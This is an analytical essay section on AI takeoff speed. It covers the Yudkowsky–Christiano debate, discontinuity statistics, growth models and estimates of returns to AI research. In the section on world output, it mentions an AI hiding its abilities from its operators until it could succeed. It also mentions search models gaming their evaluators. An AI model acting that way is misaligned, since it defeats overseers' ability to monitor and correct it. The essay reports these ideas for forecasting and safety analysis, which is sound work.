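AlphaEvolve's tile sizes and the layer widths in Uzun and colleagues' search fail the tuning test because an engineer would already vary those parameters. Lion passes, since no setting of AdamW's parameters produces it. DiscoRL passes more convincingly because people had not specified what its agents should predict. NASNet's cells are new only in how they arrange existing parts.

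None of these methods clearly rests on a new principle in Arthur's sense. The networks still learn by following gradients, and earlier optimizers had also used only the gradient's sign. DiscoRL's unlabelled predictions come closest to a new principle.

In this field, there is an earlier trend to measure jumps against. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the 1% saving in Gemini's training time equals three or four days of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of about 33,000. Even the transformer falls well short of that. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was equivalent to having 3 to 46 times as much computing, or one to four years of progress, though the figure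 may be higher for today's much larger models. A ten-year threshold would therefore miss most of the advances that AI researchers consider important.

Several products of search have been widely used. EfficientNet, an image network from 2019 whose basic version came from architecture search, became a standard choice. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used a search to select an activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to each signal, and named it Swish. Meta's Llama models and many others use it today. But other researchers had already proposed the same function, and in 2020 a human researcher, Noam Shazeer, put it into the type of layer that those models use.

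## The arguments from design search to takeoff speed

Automated search has improved many AI methods but, as far as is publicly known, has not found another design as important as the transformer. One might infer from this that AI will keep improving gradually even after AI systems take over the research. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated a version of this argument on a blog in 2008. Paul Christiano later argued for the gradualist side in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky replies to that essay, and the two argue at length, in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

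### Many small innovations

As Alexander describes it, Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which different people improved different technologies over decades, each invention gave others something to build on, and nobody can say exactly when it happened. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying, but his point about innovation doesn't depend on that prediction.

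Some AI research fits this picture well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, each adding about 14% more speed on average. When progress comes from many gains of this size, the overall curve is smooth even though each gain arrives all at once.

The curve would not stay smooth if one innovation were far larger than the rest. In a later discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger asked what we can learn about this possibility from a history of small innovations. Past inventions don't affect whether there is an algorithm that reasons like a scientist on modest computing power. They are some evidence of how often people discover such things, but they reveal little about any particular one.

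### A slightly worse version

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any economy that doubled in a year would meet the condition. World output now grows 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth nearly seven times as fast as today's.

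His case for expecting one can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI would be so valuable that many people will try hard to build it.
2. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first.
3. A slightly worse AI would be almost as useful.
4. Therefore AI will transform the economy before anyone builds the most powerful kind.

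Christiano also makes this argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months.

The premise about effort matters because Christiano expects jumps in neglected fields. He thinks DeepMind's Go program may have jumped ahead partly because a large team took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. Matrix multiplication fits his view less well, since specialists had refined the old method for 34 years before the exponent dropped to 9/4. But only a small group worked on it, and no company stood to make billions from a slightly lower exponent.

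Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse versions come first, but doubts that they come much earlier. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction in Chicago, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one. He mainly objects to the premise that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. A forerunner with 95% of the technology, he says, may have much less than 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas had done a tenth of Bitcoin's business.

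Examples on the other side are easy to find. Newcomen's steam engine lacked Watt's separate condenser and still pumped water out of mines for decades. Design search has produced both patterns. Sigmund's simple cantilever was only about 3% less stiff than the intricate one, but every version of NASA's four-armed antenna had the same blind spot overhead, which the engineers removed by switching to a single arm. How useful a slightly worse design is depends on what it lacks, so the premise needs support from facts about AI rather than a general rule about technology.

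Yudkowsky also thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads and stop AI from building houses, however capable the AI is. An AI that meant to act against its operators would also have reason to hide its abilities until it expected to succeed. He therefore expects output to grow at about its usual rate until AI suddenly kills everyone. This is a good objection to Christiano's measure, but AI's abilities could still improve continuously while output stayed on trend.

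### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky's own argument has a similar form:

1. Some inventions do almost nothing until the last essential part is in place.
2. General intelligence is one of them.
3. An AI that has it can improve its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier.
4. Therefore AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability with little warning.

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor as his model of a system with a threshold. If each fission causes 0.999 others on average, a chain that starts with one fission dies out after an average of 1,000 in total. If each causes 1.001, the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. In his discussion with Ngo, he says that systems often contain both thresholds and smooth functions, and that we picture the whole system as one smooth function only because we are ignorant of how it works.

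The reactor example can also support the case for a slower takeoff. Crossing the threshold changes the outcome completely but barely changes the growth rate. Just above it, the reaction grows by 0.1% per generation and takes about 693 generations to double. How sudden that growth seems depends on how long a generation lasts, and in AI research, a generation that includes a full-sized training run takes months.

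Even without a threshold, smooth growth on one measure can produce an abrupt change on another. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. An increase from 5 to 15 in one year leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but an increase from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. A researcher who later found the right measure would see the same steady growth in both years.

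The claim that general intelligence has a missing ingredient is harder to test. Christiano points out that AI has so far depended relatively little on single insights. Yudkowsky offers the transformer, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than specialists expected, as counterexamples. The transformer is a fair example, but by the estimate in the previous section it was worth one to four years of ordinary progress. An ingredient of that size would speed up AI noticeably but would not take it from modest to overwhelming ability.

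Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. At that point, its abilities would take perhaps a year to double, as they did under human researchers. For the doubling time to be ten seconds when AI took over the research, it would have to have fallen from more than a year without anyone using the systems in between.

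Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when this crossover happens. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a given task requires, and researchers have since done so for language models. But Christiano also said that takeoff could be sudden even on his own view if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds, because years of unused ability would take effect at once.

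### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a missing ingredient is human evolution. The argument runs:

1. Evolution changes brains in small steps.
2. Within about seven million years of splitting from chimpanzees, our ancestors' descendants were building reactors and spacecraft.
3. Therefore a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.
4. AI researchers may come across a similar change.

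Alexander adds that the number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to a species that took over the world. He also converts the seven-million-year timescale to AI's history. Seven million years is about 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. He calls that comparison forced, and it is hard to see why the two histories should run at proportional speeds.

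Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the relevant ability. Chimpanzees' survival depended very little on designing tools or passing on knowledge, so evolution may have missed easy improvements in those skills. When selection began to favour those skills, they improved quickly. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years, forgets to have a sales department, and then opens one. AI companies care about usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as they go.

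In terms of the search loop, Christiano is saying that evolution's evaluator did not score what we are interested in. A quantity that the evaluator doesn't score can change abruptly when the evaluator starts to reward it. But scoring the right thing doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. Krenn's program for designing gravitational-wave detectors was scored directly on sensitivity, and its results still went long periods without improving and then jumped. Many companies searching in parallel would probably smooth out such jumps, unless they all got stuck in the same place.

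Yudkowsky concedes that selecting for general ability should change the shape of the curve. He maintains that evolution is still evidence about the design space, because a modest number of genetic changes turned a brain that could make stone axes into one that could master nuclear physics. That seems right, but it shows only that such changes exist, not whether AI researchers will find them before or after weaker systems have transformed the economy.

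The AI researcher Richard Ngo estimated the probabilities of two claims on which he thought Christiano's reply depended. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture if evolution had selected for it. He gave a 30% chance to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

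Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was unsure that these were the right questions, a doubt his critics shared. One critic argued that simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that what each process selects for is the important difference, not how clever it is.

Ngo also considered why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40% chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use until a species has other skills. Copying is one such skill. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten learners on average before someone makes a mistake. At 95%, it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts. This could make culture suddenly useful even under direct selection, which would count against Christiano's argument.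 But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly.

### Ten large jumps

Both sides choose their examples, so a more systematic survey is useful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected suggested examples of abrupt progress, found historical data on related measures, and applied the group's discontinuity formula to each new record.

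They studied 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of at least a century was also a clear break with the trend. Ten events caused these:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
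| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
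| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks for what these events have in common. Several involved a threshold, such as the range an aeroplane needed to cross the Atlantic non-stop. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years before one had enough range, and that one was about four times as fast as the best liner.

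This case supports part of each side's argument. Yudkowsky is right that steady progress can produce a jump in a measure people care about, here the time it takes to cross an ocean. But anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes would have seen the jump coming, as Christiano would expect. Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view better, because they relied on a recently discovered physical process, needed a critical mass, and received enormous funding almost as soon as people understood they were possible.

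Other jumps had more to do with what people wanted. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It lost money for years. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and fired small shells, but it frightened Parisians from 75 miles away. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as its size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI companies want models that are useful overall, and this evidence suggests we should expect fewer jumps in usefulness than in any one benchmark.

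Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rates as a loose upper limit for technology in general, though some of the data covered only short periods, which could hide jumps. The sample is also uneven, since four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. The size of each jump depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. If ship sizes were already accelerating towards infinity, as the data for British warships suggest, the Great Eastern was only 11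 to 13 years ahead of its time. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey of 50 technologies, 12 of which (24%) had a big discontinuity. Its author guesses that only about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

On average, a trend in AI Impacts' sample had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years. That suggests about a 1% chance per decade for any one measure of AI, though people track so many AI benchmarks that a jump in one of them would not be surprising. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument that a large jump in AI is more likely than the very low base rate suggests, but it considers the question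 open.

### From refinement to takeoff

The argument from design search for a gradual takeoff would go like this:

1. Automated search mostly refines existing designs.
2. AI research is largely a search for better designs.
3. Therefore, once AI systems do the research, AI will improve mostly by refinement.
4. Therefore takeoff will be gradual.

The earlier sections support the first premise, but many of the searches could not have done anything else, because people had chosen narrow design spaces for them. An AI system that could choose its own design space would not face the same limit.

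The inference from past searches to future AI research is weaker, because past search programs were not intelligent. A genetic algorithm has no understanding of what an antenna is for, so NASA's engineers had to decide to drop three of the arms. Language models can already make some changes of this kind, and in 2026 they found new ideas in mathematics. But Epoch AI's tests suggest that they are still poor at inventing training methods, the skill that matters most here. We can therefore infer little from old search programs about a system that is good at inventing training methods.

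Even if AI research produces only refinements, takeoff could still be fast, because many refinements can arrive quickly. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Christiano himself expects rapid refinements. He describes AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year. The next section covers growth models, which show when this could happen.

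A search that takes small steps can still end far from its starting point. Topology optimization moved a little metal at a time and ended with curved panels that no bridge girder had used before. Evolution produced the human brain through small mutations. AI agents that only modify existing training methods could likewise end up with very different ones, especially if each generation of agents searches better than the last.

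Occasional new kinds of design don't imply a sudden takeoff either, because a new kind of design may bring only a tiny gain, as the 3SUM algorithm did.

### Experiments take time

The best reply to the fast view is that evaluation would limit the speed of progress. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to expect minds that think a million times faster than ours to need the usual year and a half to develop the next generation of computer chips, since they could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Alexander agrees that they would be faster, but notes that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress. In AI research, one such input is the time it takes to train a model. If a full-sized test takes three months, a company can run only four in a row each year, however quickly its agents think. It can run more tests side by side, but these cannot build on one another's results.

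Better researchers could partly get around this by learning more from each experiment or by predicting the results of large runs from small ones. How much that would help is unknown, because a method that beats another in small tests can lose to it in large runs.

Scores can also be wrong. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Models searching for crystals have already exploited their evaluators in this way. Faster research makes the problem worse if agents improve at raising the score faster than people improve at defining it.

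These limits apply unevenly. A proof checker or a speed test gives a reliable result almost immediately, so AI could improve its own software quickly while improving more slowly at judgement or running a company. The limits also do more to slow progress than to make it gradual. If researchers can test an important idea only in an occasional large run, its whole benefit may appear all at once.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

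In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky publicly predicted how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that smooth growth in model size did not determine the pace of AI progress. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

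The result counts against Christiano's forecast, but it is weaker evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. A medal requires a minimum score, so a small improvement in ability can decide whether a model gets one.

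The gradualist *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) goes further than Christiano. It argues that no level of AI ability is especially significant, that human-level AI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that comparing it with nuclear weapons leads to bad predictions. But in early 2026, according to an update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Forecasts of short timelines had met with more scepticism over the previous year. The original article had described AI as getting gradually but relentlessly more useful every month.

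Neither change of mood settles the older argument. People who expect a sudden takeoff say that smooth progress so far is weak evidence against one, because they expected the break to come when AI could do AI research by itself. World output is not yet doubling every four years, so even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, has not appeared. But AI may be close to one of his earlier milestones, which is making further AI progress twice as fast with all the real bottlenecks included. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic matches that figure, though only for that one company. If his illustrative timetable applied to Anthropic, the speed would double again around spring 2027.

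## How small steps and rare jumps change the pace of improvement

In Christiano's timetable, each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the one before. That is possible only if new ideas never get harder to find. A simple growth model that allows for ideas getting harder to find shows that progress can accelerate enormously without any large step.

### Small steps only

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the same computers do more research, so research speed is proportional to the level of the software. The *returns to research*, *r*, are the number of times that level doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

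1. To double the software, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last.
2. After each doubling, research goes twice as fast.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

At *r* = 1, for example, going from 100 units of research to 200 doubles the software. The next doubling needs another 200 units, but research is now twice as fast, so it takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives:

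| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 75 months | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 40 months | 41 months |

The last column is the sum of a series, which for *r* = 2 is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71). The sum is finite only when *r* is above 1.

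Progress is smooth in every row. A doubling can consist of about 300 improvements of 0.23% each. In the tenth doubling at *r* = 2, the AI would make about 19 of these improvements a day, and a graph of its performance would still show no jump.

The model assumes that doubling the amount of research done in parallel doubles what it achieves. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, all the factors in the second column move closer to 1, but the threshold stays at *r* = 1.

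### Why the doublings run out

For *r* above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. But an AI has to design, train and start using its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

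Suppose the minimum is three months, about the length of a large training run. At *r* = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, and at *r* = 1.2, the thirteenth does. If each generation then brings one more doubling, the software improves at a steady 16-fold a year. Growth could keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger gain than the last, but it still would not reach infinity in finite time.

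Some feedback loops are much shorter, such as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as automation shortens the generation time, stay fast but steady for a while, and then level off as it neared some limit of hardware, algorithms or data.

Ord also warns against reading too much into a short record. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but a quantity that kept growing in this pattern would never become infinite. Some measures can also become infinite harmlessly, such as the average time between a machine's errors once it makes none.

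### Rare large gains

Two hypothetical fields each average one tenfold gain every 40 months. In the first, performance rises by 5.9% every month. In the second, performance has a 1 in 40 chance each month of rising tenfold and otherwise stays the same.

After ten years, the first field has improved exactly 1,000-fold. The second field averages three tenfold gains over the same period, but has only a 23% chance of having had exactly three. It has a 5% chance of not having improved at all and an 8% chance of having improved at least a million-fold.

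The difference in warning is larger still. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 100 times today's performance. In the steady field, developers have a system half as good as the dangerous one a year beforehand, and one a tenth as good 40 months beforehand. In the field with rare jumps, nobody builds a system half as good. Developers get one a tenth as good, but there is a 26% chance that the dangerous one follows within a year. The chance of a jump in the next month is 1 in 40 however long it has been since the last one, so developers can't use the wait to predict when the next will come.

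These jumps would be small by AI Impacts' formula. At the long-run average rate, a tenfold gain takes 40 months, so one that comes a month after the last record is only 3.25 years ahead of trend.

A jump also affects the growth that follows it. Suppose *r* = 0.7, the doubling time is 12 months, and a new kind of design makes the software ten times better overnight. Research is then ten times faster. If later improvements need as much work as they would have without the jump, the next doubling takes 1.2 months, and eight doublings follow in under three years before the pace falls back to about one a year. But if improvements get harder as the software gets better, whether it got better gradually or by a jump, the next doubling takes 32 months because the jump has used up the easier improvements.

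Growth models usually assume the second case, but design search has examples of both. The curved panels in the bridge girder left plenty to tune, while the 9/4 method for multiplying matrices left no room to lower the exponent.

### An AI that searches for better algorithms

niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulates how jumps might arise when an AI looks for a better version of its own algorithm. The possible algorithms are points on a grid, and each has a value for how good it is. A program for drawing artificial mountains supplies the values, so neighbouring points tend to be similar. The AI starts at a random point and repeats this cycle:

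1. Its hardware grows by 0.1%.
2. Its intelligence is set to the value of its current point multiplied by its hardware.
3. It moves to the best adjacent point, if that is an improvement.
4. It tests every point in a block around it and moves to the best one. The more intelligent it is, the larger the block.

An AI on a local peak stays there while its hardware slowly widens the block. Once the block includes a higher point, the AI moves there at once, and its greater intelligence widens the block again.

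Each run lasted 2,048 cycles, or a little over four years if hardware doubles every 18 months. Hardware growth alone multiplies intelligence by 7.7 over that period. Nine of the 14 runs had jumps after the first cycle. Four of these had one jump, four had two, and one had three. One jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent.

niplav lists many weaknesses. Real algorithms do not form a grid, most of them are useless and a few are excellent, whereas the mountain program makes most points fairly good. The largest grid had only 43 million points, and niplav ran each setting once. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorses the post much.

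A more serious problem when applying the model to AI research is its assumption that testing more algorithms takes no extra time. The AI tests every point in a block in one cycle, whatever the block's size, and the number of points grows roughly with the square of the AI's intelligence. An AI ten times as intelligent therefore tests about 100 times as many algorithms in the same time. The model does show that steady growth in resources can produce jumps, but its jump rate depends on an invented landscape.

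### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on *r* come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers propose changes, test them in huge numbers of games, and record how much each one helps. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares those gains with the number of tests. For other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of researchers who had published.

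Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted papers for one estimate and used OpenAI's staff and computing power for another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to the second, dividing the growth rate of algorithms by that of research inputs.

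| Estimate | Field | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83, standard error 0.15 |
| Epoch AI | Four other kinds of software | medians above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | Three areas of AI | central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs | Language models | about 0.96, from their growth rates |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | about 1 |
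| Epoch AI | The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The software estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, and most are very uncertain. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as the shortcut connections in language models, which came largely from computer vision. Company figures leave out academic research, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true *r* may be higher.

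The result also depends on the measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress that covers all stages of training. With the same inputs, that estimate would make *r* about 2.1.

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it. For the same values of *r*, the formula above gives 39 to 99 months when the first doubling takes 12 months, so their scenario must start from a much shorter doubling time.

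### Limits from computing power

These estimates of *r* imply acceleration only if AI workers can do research without more computers for experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of a company's research spending goes on computing. In a standard economic model, doubling the workforce but not the computers then multiplies research by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 3, and none of the estimates is that high. Even at *r* = 1.9, each doubling would take 1.14 times as long as the last.

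In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing at AI companies. Their two models gave opposite answers. In one, total computing power is what counts, and researchers can largely make up for a lack of it. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the biggest AI models, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra computing.

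With more efficient training, an experiment of a fixed size takes less compute, but this helps little in the second case. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and that more research might improve these predictions. They consider the question open.

A shortage of computing power for the final training run could also limit improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the run. In that case, automated research could produce excellent algorithms that bring no benefit until the company has more chips.

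They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. Progress can accelerate while AI improves the easy parts, then stall on the rest. For example, even if AlphaEvolve had made the matrix routines it optimized instantaneous, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

People may be one of the slower parts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. As a rough guide, if people still did a tenth of the work, one step after another and at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster.

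Cunningham and colleagues test several of these effects together using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single score. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, or 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have been about nine times as productive. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising, so it could be close to the 15% threshold.

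Davidson had earlier modelled the whole transition, including investment in chips. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) gives the model's median time from 20% to 100% automation as about three years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

### What design searches can measure

Evidence from design search bears on some of these parameters much more than others.

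| Evidence | What it could help estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of gains and effort over many years, as for Stockfish | *r* in that field | *r* for AI research |
| Full logs of searches, such as the 121 that Pelleriti and colleagues collected | how often large gains occur, and their size | how often they occur once an AI chooses the design space |
| Different methods on one problem, as in Sigmund's cantilever | how many tests a better method saves | whether large training runs allow similar savings |
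| The same method at several scales, as with new optimizers | how large experiments have to be | whether better theory could replace them |

Sigmund's gradient method needed thousands fewer evaluations than the evolutionary algorithm because its simulator also calculated the effect of every small change to the design. Nobody can do the same calculation for the choice between two training methods.

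The antennas, evolved circuits and proposed crystals don't help us estimate *r*, because nobody has a long record of both performance and research effort for them. They also don't show how much faster research goes when AI improves. NASA's program, for example, did not get better at designing antennas by producing a good one. AlphaEvolve slightly reduced the cost of training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, but one small saving is far too little evidence to estimate how strong the feedback is.
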